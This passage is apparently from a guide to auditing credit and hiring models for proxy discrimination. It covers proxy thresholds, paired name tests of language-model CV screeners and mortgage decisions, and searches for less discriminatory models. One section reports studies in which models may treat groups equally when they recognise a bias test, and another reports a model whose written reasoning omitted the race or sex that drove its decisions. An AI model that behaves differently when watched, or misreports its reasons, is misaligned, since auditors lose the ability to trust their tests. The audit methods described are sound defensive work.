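The auditor first divides the input's values into regions. For a categorical input such as occupation, each category is a region. For a numerical input such as income, the auditor can sort people by income and split them into ten equal groups. The auditor then calculates the protected group's share of the people in each region and takes the largest share. The input is a proxy if that share reaches the threshold T:

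T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the protected group's base rate, its share of everyone in the data. B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. If B is 10, people in the protected group must be ten times as likely as everyone else to fall in the region.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of belonging to the group by the strength of the evidence. If the group's share π is 0.10, there is one member for every nine other people. Evidence of strength 10 changes this to ten members for every nine others, so the threshold T is 10/19, or 0.53. If π is 0.03, the same evidence changes 3 members for every 97 others to 30 for every 97, so T is 30/127, or 0.24. In the credit union example, the minority makes up 10 per cent of applicants, so the threshold is 0.53. It makes up 96 per cent of the account holders, which is far above that threshold, so the auditor would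 flag the input.

A single threshold for every group would be much harder for small groups to reach. If the auditor always required a share of 95 per cent, the evidence would need a strength of 19 for a group that makes up half the data, but 614 for one that makes up 3 per cent.

The largest share may be high by chance, especially if the auditor tests many small regions. Sharma therefore suggests replacing each share with a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of a Beta(s + ½, n − s + ½) distribution, where s of the n people in the region belong to the group. For the 48 account holders out of 50, the estimate is about 0.89. Sharma also ignored values held by fewer than 30 people. With narrower regions, the auditor can find smaller pockets but gets more false alarms, and may miss a pocket that straddles two regions.

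Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 invented records, with a group that made up 20 per cent of the data and a B of 19, which gives a threshold of 0.83. When the true strength of evidence was 40, the average test result was 0.89 for an input that rose steadily with group membership, 0.86 for one with a pocket in the middle of its range and 0.85 for a value held by 1 per cent of people. Their correlations were 0.62, 0.02 and 0.18, so a correlation cut-off that caught the first input could easily have missed the other two. But when the true strength was exactly 19, the average results were between 0.74 and 0.81, below the threshold, so the test will often miss borderline proxies.

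The table gives some of Sharma's results for the census data, also with a B of 19. The auditor would flag every value in the table except "United States".

| Value | People with it | Protected group | Group's share of everyone | Threshold | Group's share of people with this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | 19,716 | Men | 66.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Occupation: private household service | 242 | Women | 33.2% | 90.4% | 94.2% |
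| Country: Haiti | 75 | Black | 9.6% | 66.8% | 96.0% |
| Country: China | 122 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 37.9% | 97.5% |
| Country: United States | 43,832 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 37.9% | 1.0% |
| Country: Dominican Republic | 103 | "Other" race | 0.8% | 13.7% | 20.4% |

In the last row, about four-fifths of the people from the Dominican Republic did not belong to the group for which the test flagged that value, so a model that penalised it would mostly affect people outside the group. This happens because the test requires the same strength of evidence for every group. For the same reason, the threshold for white people, who made up 85.5 per cent of the data, was 99.1 per cent, and no value reached it. The auditor should report the group's actual share as well as the strength of evidence, so that readers can see whom a penalty would affect.

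The test examines one input at a time, so it would miss the combination of school and leaving date. It is also less sensitive when the auditor has only estimates of group membership. In one of Sharma's examples, a true share of 95 per cent appears as 86 per cent, so the auditor has to lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold does not work for postcodes if the auditor estimated race partly from addresses, because the labels then depend partly on the postcode. A postcode test therefore needs people's own answers about their race.

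### Who sets the threshold

Regulators have not set a threshold for how much an input may reveal about group membership, so each lender chooses its own. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. One lawyer complained that there were "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance".

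The choice of B can decide whether an input counts as a proxy. Using 2018 Californian census data, Sharma tested whether education revealed membership of the category "some other race", which made up 11.7 per cent of people. Among those without a high-school diploma, the cautious estimate of the group's share was 29 per cent. Education is therefore a proxy if B is 3, which sets the threshold at 28 per cent, but not if B is 10, which sets it at 57 per cent.

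Sharma suggests comparing new inputs with ones that lenders already accept, such as credit scores. If 12 per cent of a lender's applicants are Black but 25 per cent of the lowest-scoring tenth are, the strength of evidence is (25/75) / (12/88), or 2.4. The lender could reasonably regard a new input with a strength of 2 as no more revealing than the credit score.

Lenders accept credit scores despite these group differences because the scores predict default. One engineer told Black and colleagues that Black borrowers may have lower scores on average, but that their observed default risk is also higher. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination, this is a good defence if the score also separates safer from riskier borrowers within each racial group. The score could still have an unjustified disparate impact. The defence also does not justify using equally revealing inputs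 such as phone brand, which, unlike a credit score, does not summarise how someone has handled debt.

It therefore makes sense to use a higher B for a borrower's own repayment record and a lower one for inputs with a less obvious connection to repayment. Relman Colfax recommended that Upstart make a similar distinction, with stricter limits on graduation year than on ordinary credit data. The people who choose B should record their reasons before they see any results. Developers should not choose B alone, because they could lose useful inputs if it is lower.

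In Europe, an auditor cannot settle whether an input is lawful by choosing B. Weerts and colleagues explain that using an input "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination, which an organisation generally cannot justify. British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages has the characteristic. In the leading case, a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it was direct discrimination even though it did not affect all of them.

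The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict about exact correspondence, but it has held that country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin. It might not, then, treat "China" as inextricably linked to ethnicity, despite the 97.5 per cent figure in the census data. Weerts and colleagues think "husband" is almost certainly linked to sex in this way. A European auditor who finds a value that only one group has should take legal advice, however strong the evidence.

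### Red, yellow and green lists

Many lenders turn these judgements into lists. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that red-list inputs are not allowed in models, yellow-list inputs need further analysis, and green-list inputs have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Reviewers usually first ask whether an input is itself a protected characteristic and whether it has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then measure its correlation with protected groups.

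Sharma's test can support such a list if the lender chooses two values of B as cutoffs. For example, the lender might list inputs below 3 as green, from 3 to 10 as yellow and above 10 as red. The numbers should not replace the reviewers' judgement. The length of an applicant's credit history is strongly related to age, but it also reflects the applicant's own experience with credit. The default rate at an applicant's college, which Earnest used, reflects other people's repayments, so a reviewer should question it even if it scores low on the test.

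The main danger of a green list is that people stop testing the inputs on it. One lawyer said their firm saw little value in statistical tests of models built on credit data or the usual application questions, partly because it was not sure what it would change. An engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex and showed little interest in other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, whose reviews may be quite different.

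An auditor can check the lender's list of inputs against the live model. Every input the model uses should appear on the list, and each yellow input should have a dated explanation of why the lender approved it. The auditor should also trace each input to its source data, because a red input can reappear under another name. For example, if graduation year is on the red list, the model should not use "years since last qualification" either.

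Lists also classify whole inputs, but the problem may be a single value. Occupation might generally belong on the green list, but in the census data one occupation identified women 94 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore test green inputs too and record any revealing values separately, so that the lender can restrict or adjust those values and keep the rest of the input.

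## Testing whether the system uses those inputs

An input that reveals group membership has no effect if the model ignores it, so the auditor also has to test whether the model uses it. In increasing order of difficulty, the auditor can read the model's weights, remove the input and retrain, change the input in the live system, or trace the input's effects through other inputs. Correlations between inputs can distort the results of all four tests.

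### Reading, removing and changing an input

Suppose a lender's model takes 15 points off an applicant's score for living in district A and another 15 for applying at the district A branch. Nearly everyone who lives there uses that branch. 80 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants live in the district.

If a model simply adds up weighted inputs, the auditor can read each weight, or coefficient. Multiplying an input's weight by the difference between the groups' averages for that input gives its contribution to the gap in their scores. For the address, that is 15 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 9 points. This proves that the formula uses the address, but the branch adds almost 9 points more, so an auditor who looked only at the address would find about half the effect. Correlation between the inputs can also exaggerate a weight. A model with −45 for the address and +15 for the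 branch would treat most residents exactly as this one does.

If the model is too complex to read, the auditor can remove the address, retrain the model on the same cases and compare the scores. If the scores change, the address gave the model information that its other inputs could not replace. In this example the scores would hardly change, because the new model would take about 30 points off for the branch instead. That would show that the lender doesn't need the address, but not that the deployed model ignores it. To measure the effect of the district, the auditor has to remove both the address and the branch.

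Weerts and colleagues describe a more direct test. The auditor changes one input to the deployed model, leaves the rest alone and compares the outputs. The auditor only needs to be able to submit cases, so a company can run the test on a model it has bought. If the score changes, it depends on that input for that applicant. The change matters most when it moves the score across the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 60, an applicant from district A who scored 50 would pass with a different address. An applicant who scored 40 would still fail with that change, but would pass if the auditor also changed the branch.

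Changing one input at a time can also produce records of people who could not exist, such as a woman whose relationship to the householder is "husband". Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that two models can give the same decision for every real person while only one of them appears biased, because their decisions differ for an impossible person. The auditor should therefore change linked inputs together and check that the edited cases resemble real ones.

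### Effects that pass through other inputs

Weerts and colleagues give an example that the first three tests would miss. A model for hiring software engineers weights years of programming experience heavily and degree subject hardly at all. But people who study software start programming as students, so their subject gives them more experience. If each year adds 5 points and they have three more years on average, studying software adds an average of 15 points through experience. Changing only the degree subject in the live model would still barely affect the score.

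A causal test estimates what would happen if an applicant had studied another subject and gained the experience that goes with it. The auditor has to assume which inputs affect which, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong estimate. For example, if keen programmers both choose software degrees and start programming early, the degree itself may add much less than three years of experience. Even with a correct estimate, the auditor still has to judge whether the effect is improper, since experience is relevant to the job.

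In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 CVs that reflected US population statistics for five occupations, and had language models and image-reading models score them out of 100. They then used causal methods to estimate how much of the difference in scores between groups came through education and experience, and how much through the name and home state.

The researchers analysed 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and protected characteristic. Both routes mattered in 53. In six, opposing effects cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have shown no difference. Sex and race were not stated or visible in 80 of the combinations, but in 49 of these the researchers found an effect that came through neither route. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred sex or race from other details. The models saw only the CV, so the researchers must have measured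 some of those details too coarsely, or their estimates contain errors.

The researchers chose which details to count as qualifications and acknowledge that others might sort them differently. An employer should make that choice before seeing the results.

### Explaining a single decision

An auditor may need to know whether a proxy affected one applicant. Sonna and Grastien look for a minimal set of the applicant's details that guarantees the decision, whatever the other details are. A computer removes one detail at a time and puts it back if someone who shares the remaining details could get a different decision. If only men could have all the details in the final set, those details together are a proxy for sex.

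Sonna and Grastien tried this with a small neural network and a simplified set of German credit data. The model rated an applicant they call Yahya a good risk. The explanation had five parts, including that he was single and wanted to buy a car. His sex was not one of them, but the data contained no single women who wanted car loans, so the explanation could apply only to men. The researchers classify this as proxy discrimination, but they consider the decision fair because they found a matching explanation for women, with the same age, savings and loan-length categories, that led to the same rating.

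The method relies on a list of facts about real applicants. "No single woman wants a car loan" is more likely to be a gap in a small dataset than a fact about women, so a larger dataset might reverse the finding. If none of the listed facts mentions sex, the method cannot find any proxy for it.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, from August 2026, proposes a simpler test. The auditor lists the protected characteristics and their proxies, resets them all to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it. The study tested this on a model trained on US census data, with high income standing in for selection by an employer. The model used sex, race and age as inputs.

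The decision changed in 8.0 per cent of 14,653 test cases, but only 0.9 per cent were rejections that became acceptances. One such applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The study recommends reviewing the cases with the largest changes in score first. The top 5 per cent of cases contained 55 per cent of the rejections that would be reversed, compared with 6 per cent if reviewers chose cases by group membership. But an auditor who has rescored everyone already knows which rejections would be reversed and can review those first.

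Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45. But the study's figures imply that it would also cut the share of applicants accepted from 12.8 to about 6.6 per cent, because about 7 per cent of all applicants would lose an acceptance and 0.9 per cent would gain one. The study advises organisations to send flagged cases to human reviewers instead of reversing them automatically.

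The ratio stayed below 0.8 because education and working hours, which the study classified as legitimate qualifications, were also correlated with sex. The test resets only the inputs on the auditor's list. An unlisted proxy has the same effect on both scores, so comparing them does not reveal it. If a large group difference remains after the reset, the auditor should re-examine the unlisted inputs.

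### Designing a paired test for free text

When a language model reads CVs, the auditor has to change clues in the text rather than a postcode column. Some clues are easy to edit, such as the word "women's" in the name of a sports team, but others, such as writing style, are much harder to isolate. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that identity can leak from the rest of the text even after names are removed.

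The usual solution is a paired test. The auditor submits the same CV or loan file twice, changing only a sign of group membership, and compares the outputs. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In an experiment published in 2004, CVs with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with distinctively Black names.

An auditor who uses one name per group cannot tell the effect of the group from the effect of that name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 full names for each racial group and put none of them on more than 12 CVs. The auditor should compare CVs with different names, rather than a named CV with a nameless one, because having any name can change the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored named CVs higher than nameless ones and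 others scored them lower.

The auditor should use the same prompt, model version and settings as the live system, and the same code that turns the model's reply into a decision. If the system ranks several candidates at once, the auditor should rotate their order. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that being listed first raised candidates by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names they tested.

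Language models can also give different answers to the same request, even at the setting meant to prevent this. The auditor should therefore repeat some requests unchanged and include pairs in which both names come from the same group. If 5 per cent of unchanged requests get a different decision when repeated, then a 6 per cent rate of disagreement between Black and white names is mostly noise. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely, because the gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups will usually be larger by chance than the gap between two.

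A thousand pairs made from 12 CVs are much weaker evidence than a thousand pairs each made from a different CV, because a quirk of one CV affects many pairs. An auditor who reuses CVs should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole CVs, with all their pairs, instead of individual pairs.

The test also needs realistic context. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs and instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. When the researchers added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap in interview rates to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

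The gaps in these three models disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but came back in an older Claude model when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An auditor who tested a shortened version of an employer's prompt could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

### When a paired test and the impact ratio disagree

Suppose a CV screener assesses 1,000 pairs, each containing the same CV under name A and name B. Both versions pass in 240 pairs, only version A passes in 60, only version B passes in 30, and neither passes in 670.

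The standard test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different results. If the name made no difference, those 90 pairs should split about evenly. With b pairs favouring the first name and c favouring the second, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A result this large would occur by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.002). Yet 300 CVs pass under the first name and 270 under the second, so the impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

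The two results disagree because McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, while the impact ratio measures its size. If only 30 pairs had passed under both names, the test statistic would still be 10, but the selection rates would be 9 and 6 per cent and the ratio would be 0.67. With a tenth as many pairs in the original proportions, the ratio would still be 0.90, but the statistic would be 1, which could easily arise by chance.

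Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If an auditor treated the two sets of CVs as unrelated groups and used the ordinary z-test, they would get a z of 1.5 and find no significant difference. The ordinary z-test accounts for the possibility that one group has better CVs by luck, which cannot happen when the CVs are identical.

An employer should not treat the 0.90 as a pass. The four-fifths rule is a rough screen for differences between real applicants, whose qualifications vary. In this test the qualifications are the same, so the name explains the difference. That is closer to disparate treatment, for which the law has no 20 per cent allowance. A US claimant might still have to prove intent, though. Real applicants with the second kind of name would face this penalty on top of any other disadvantage.

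### What tests of CV screeners have found

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest paired tests of language models. They matched fictional candidates to about 6,000 real US job postings and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, and 13 of the models assessed 48,048 pairs that differed by sex. The table shows six of the models.

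| Model and release date | Passed under white name only | Passed under Black name only | Gap by race (percentage points) | Gap by sex (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12, favouring white names | 1.92, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | Not significant | 5.80, favouring women |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61, favouring Black names | 1.85, favouring women |
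| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01, favouring Black names | 0.84, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.60, favouring Black names | 0.67, favouring women |

The oldest model favoured men and white candidates, and human recruiters had also favoured white candidates in earlier experiments. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

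Most of these gaps are small compared with the selection rates, except for Claude 3 Haiku's. It passed only about a quarter of candidates, so with a 5.8-point gap, men passed about 79% as often as women, just under the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who checked only for bias against women and Black applicants would have missed this gap.

The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the question. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate each candidate's salary. All five gave estimates that were on average 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews in the other study, estimated $899 more for men.

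Part of this gap came from wording, because the male CVs used descriptions such as "decisive" and the female ones used descriptions such as "empathetic". The researchers therefore gave 300 CVs identical descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior HR expert. Where the effect was statistically detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

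Vohra and Ravikiran found the least bias. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test in advance and made 40,726 requests. None of 36 planned comparisons between white names and those of other groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's. But the study used only 12 fictional CVs, short prompts and no signals other than names, so an employer whose prompt describes its culture and asks for the top 10 per cent cannot rely on its results.

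Together, these studies suggest that recent models answering a plain yes-or-no question are unlikely to show the old pattern of bias against Black names. They do not show which way a particular employer's system is biased. Employers also cannot rely on a published ranking to choose a vendor. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias tests on ten leading models and found that the tests detected bias but generally disagreed on which models were worse.

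The auditor also cannot rely on a model's explanation of its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

### Language models and mortgage files

Loan files often describe the neighbourhood as well as the applicant. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's minority percentage and relative income with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Four small open models then decided whether to approve each version.

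Three of the models refused the original versions significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of the originals and 34.0 per cent of the altered versions. It therefore approved the originals 0.69 times as often, although the personal finances in both versions were identical. Real lenders had refused all the applications in the study, so the refusal rates are not typical. Small differences in neighbourhood income could also explain a little of the gap.

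The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority neighbourhood. An auditor who compared only decisions would have missed this. US lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused, so a paired test of a lending system should compare the reasons too.

Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. A simpler remedy is for the lender to leave the minority percentage out of the prompt. The auditor should read the full text that the model receives before testing, then repeat the paired test with real addresses, since a model may infer the kind of neighbourhood from the address.

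This contrasts sharply with Vohra and Ravikiran's lending result, but the two studies used different signals and models. One gave names to recent large models, while the other gave an explicit minority percentage to small, older ones. More detail does not always increase bias. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which stated the borrower's race, a simple prompt produced larger gaps in recommended interest rates than one with more financial information.

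### Does a name change only race?

Names also convey education, income and citizenship. *AgentFairBench* acknowledges that Hispanic names may suggest that a person was born abroad. A gap in outcomes between two sets of names might therefore reflect class or nationality rather than race.

For an employer, it often makes little practical difference whether the system is responding to the race or the class that a name suggests. A name isn't a qualification, and a system that marks people down for names that suggest poverty will still disadvantage Black applicants if they have those names more often. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy or answering a claim of intentional discrimination. The auditor can investigate it by including names with different class associations within each racial group. If working-class white names do as badly as working-class Black ones, class is the more likely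 explanation.

Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and instead added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges might also differ in prestige, so this preference alone does not show that the models were responding to race. However, the researchers had identified a pattern in the internal activity of several open models that distinguished Black from white people in unrelated texts. When they neutralised it, the college gap shrank substantially, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race. An employer cannot repeat this test on a vendor's model without access to the model's internals.

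A deeper objection is that race affects schooling, work and where people live, so an auditor cannot change it while holding the rest of a person's life constant. Weerts and colleagues describe this debate as unresolved. A paired test therefore measures only how the system responds to a signal of race, such as a name. A system can treat both names identically and still have a low impact ratio, because the CVs already reflect disadvantages in schooling and work.

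### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better when it can tell that someone is checking it for bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When Lukk attached the names to different requests, equal splits fell to 2 per cent and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

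Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about what such requests were for. When the candidates were identical except for their names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But the models also gave equal rankings to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal treatment may be the sensible response to identical applications, so it does not prove that the models were hiding a preference.

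In either case, the auditor should avoid showing the model two copies of the same application in the same request. If the live system assesses one person at a time, the auditor can send each version separately. If it ranks several people, they can spread the names across CVs of different quality, so that each group has each CV and each position equally often over the whole test. With this arrangement, models described only 2 per cent of requests as fairness tests. Old applications in the live system's usual format should be even harder to recognise as tests.

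Such a test may find nothing because it is too weak, so the auditor should also plant a known bias in the results and check that the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran lowered one group by 0.5 places in the triage rankings, and their method estimated the penalty at 0.48 places. It could not reliably detect a planted penalty of 0.1 places, so finding nothing would not rule out a bias that small.

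## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

If an audit finds an objective gap, the organisation should correct the target before comparing models, because the comparison means little until managers agree on what the models should predict. If the audit finds a group difference, the organisation should next look for another model or rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller difference.

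The search for a less discriminatory alternative is the last of three steps in a US disparate-impact case, under the laws that still allow one. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart's lending model, followed the same steps. It first looked for groups that did markedly worse under the model, which for approvals meant a statistically significant difference and an impact ratio below 0.90. It did not adjust this ratio for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate measure of creditworthiness may have a less discriminatory substitute. It then assumed, without testing, that the model served a legitimate business need. Because the ratio for Black applicants was low, the firm looked for a model that would serve that need with less disparity.

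### The stated objective decides which alternatives count

In the health-cost case, the model trained on chronic conditions was a good alternative if the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, but not if it wanted to find the patients who cost the most.

Upstart's case depended partly on the same point. Its model predicts both default and early repayment, and combines them into an expected cash flow. Upstart objected that the monitors' approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate. But Relman Colfax found that a potential alternative predicted default alone essentially as well as the existing model, so Upstart would have lost almost no accuracy by switching if its only objective had been to find people who would repay.

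A company could define its objective so narrowly that only its current model qualifies. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points out that each extra performance requirement leaves fewer models to choose from, and argues that companies should have to justify their measure of performance. A dated record of the objective shows an auditor when each requirement was added. The auditor should be suspicious of any requirement that first appears after someone has found an alternative.

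### Changing the target or the inputs

Black and colleagues note in the same legal paper that developers can often build a new target by combining or transforming data they already have, as researchers did with US tax audits. To compare two models with different targets, the auditor should test both against the independent measure used in the equal-score test, because each model's accuracy at predicting its own target would not show which one serves the purpose better.

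The usual way to search over inputs in US lending is to remove one at a time, retrain the model and check the disparity. In Black and colleagues' lending interviews, most of the practitioners who described their searches relied mainly on this "drop-one" method, though one engineer said it no longer works. A complex model can often reconstruct a missing input from the others, as the earlier example of the address and the bank branch showed. Upstart's monitors instead used an optimisation program to search combinations of inputs, and also varied the model's training settings.

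A lender can also keep an input but alter it. Upstart caps some time-related inputs so that they reveal less about whether an applicant is 62 or older. It also compares colleges by their graduates' average income, and now compares those it classes as minority-serving with each other. This removes the average difference between minority-serving colleges and others. But the adjustment depends on the racial make-up of the student body, so a lender should take legal advice before copying it.

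Sharma proposed a more general way to alter an input that the test for revealing values has flagged. A second model, the adjuster, uses the applicant's other inputs to calculate a correction, which the lender adds to the flagged input. In training, the computer minimises the sum of two terms:

(largest group share in any region of the adjusted input)² + λ × (average squared correction)

A small λ allows large corrections, which hide more about group membership but also lose more of the useful information. The adjuster needs protected data only during training.

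Sharma tested the method on the Californian census data in which education had revealed whether people belonged to the category "some other race", training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. Sharma measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who earned more than $50,000 than to a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Removing education reduced the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows how much of education's contribution each version kept with a neural network as the adjuster.

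| Version of the education input | Group's share in the most revealing region | Share of education's AUC contribution kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 100% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 51% |
| Moderate random noise added | 26% | 11% |
| Removed | 11% | 0% |

Adjustment was clearly better than adding noise, and it kept much of the accuracy that removal would have lost. But Sharma measured only how much the input revealed, not whether the gap in outcomes shrank. The method also doesn't address combinations of other inputs, and a lender might struggle to explain a refusal that depended on an adjusted figure.

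### Training many models and comparing them

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 500 men and 500 women would all repay a loan, and two models each wrongly refuse 100 of them. The first refuses 20 men and 80 women, so it approves 96 per cent of the men and 84 per cent of the women. The second refuses 50 of each, so it approves 90 per cent of both. Researchers call the existence of different but equally accurate models "model multiplicity". In a legal paper, Black and colleagues argue that model multiplicity means a model with a disparity almost always has an equally accurate, less discriminatory alternative.

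Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple way to find a less discriminatory model. They trained 10,000 versions of each kind of model, either on random resamples of the training data or from different random starting points. From up to 100 of these, they picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, then measured its performance on a third. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the picked versions with the average version on a census dataset. "Usefulness" is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate.

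| Model | Change in the selection-rate gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen version also had the smallest gap on the third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | Not significant | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new starting point | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

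None of the reductions was significant on a much smaller German credit dataset, which had little disparity to begin with. Random retraining is easy, but these gains are modest. A lender with an impact ratio of 0.74 will probably need to vary more than the random seed. Some lenders in the interviews by Black and colleagues train thousands of models with different designs and choose the least discriminatory one whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

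Some lenders argue that reducing a disparity must also reduce accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is unavoidable. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in one group would repay a loan, and 400 of the 1,000 in a second group would. Usefulness is defined as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect model approves only the people who would repay, so its usefulness is 1. To equalise approval rates, it could approve another 200 people in the second group, all of whom would default. The false positive rate would then be 200 out of the 1,000 defaulters across both groups, and usefulness would fall to 0.8.

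A lender that approves 80 per cent of good borrowers and 20 per cent of bad ones has a usefulness of only 0.6. In principle, then, some decision rule would be at least as useful and have no disparity. The lender may lack the information to find that rule, but it cannot claim that the trade-off is mathematically inevitable.

Laufer and colleagues also describe a more systematic search by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, who use an optimisation program to find models that add up weighted inputs. The program reduces disparity in a fixed dataset while limiting both false positives and false negatives. Finding the least discriminatory model of any kind can require an impractical amount of computation, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with complete information about its applicants could efficiently find one that comes very close. This result is a reason to expect firms to search seriously,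 though not perfectly, since real firms have only samples.

### Penalties in training and a different cut-off

Developers can also reduce disparity during training. With a fairness penalty, training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of the gap between groups. With adversarial debiasing, a second model measures disparities in the first and provides feedback that reduces them. One engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues said that a related method had far more effect than drop-one.

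Upstart told its monitors that adversarial debiasing was effective and quick to compute, but the monitors did not validate this. Citing operating costs, the company planned to use the technique for disparate impact only when an impact ratio fell below 0.80, and to search for alternatives by more traditional methods when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. Relman Colfax recommended using adversarial debiasing for any ratio below 0.90 if it worked.

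Changing the cut-off requires no retraining. The lender in the earlier example gained from any loan with a default risk below 5 per cent but refused everyone above 3 per cent. Suppose it approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants at the 3 per cent cut-off, and 80 and 66 per cent at the 5 per cent cut-off. Raising the cut-off improves the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.83 and adds profitable loans, if the risk estimates are accurate. But Black applicants are 1.45 times as likely as white applicants to be refused at the lower cut-off and 1.7 times as likely at the higher one, so the auditor should report both the impact ratio and the refusal ratio. Setting a separate cut-off for each race would be disparate treatment.

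### Choosing between three models

Suppose a lender compares its current model with two alternatives. It has measured each model's AUC on 10,000 past borrowers, 1,000 of whom defaulted, and counted each model's approvals among 4,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. Each model approves 2,000 of the white applicants. As before, a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $9,500.

| | Current model | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
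|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.715 |
| Difference from current AUC (95% range) | – | −0.002 (−0.008 to 0.004) | −0.025 (−0.032 to −0.018) |
| Black applicants approved | 370 | 415 | 450 |
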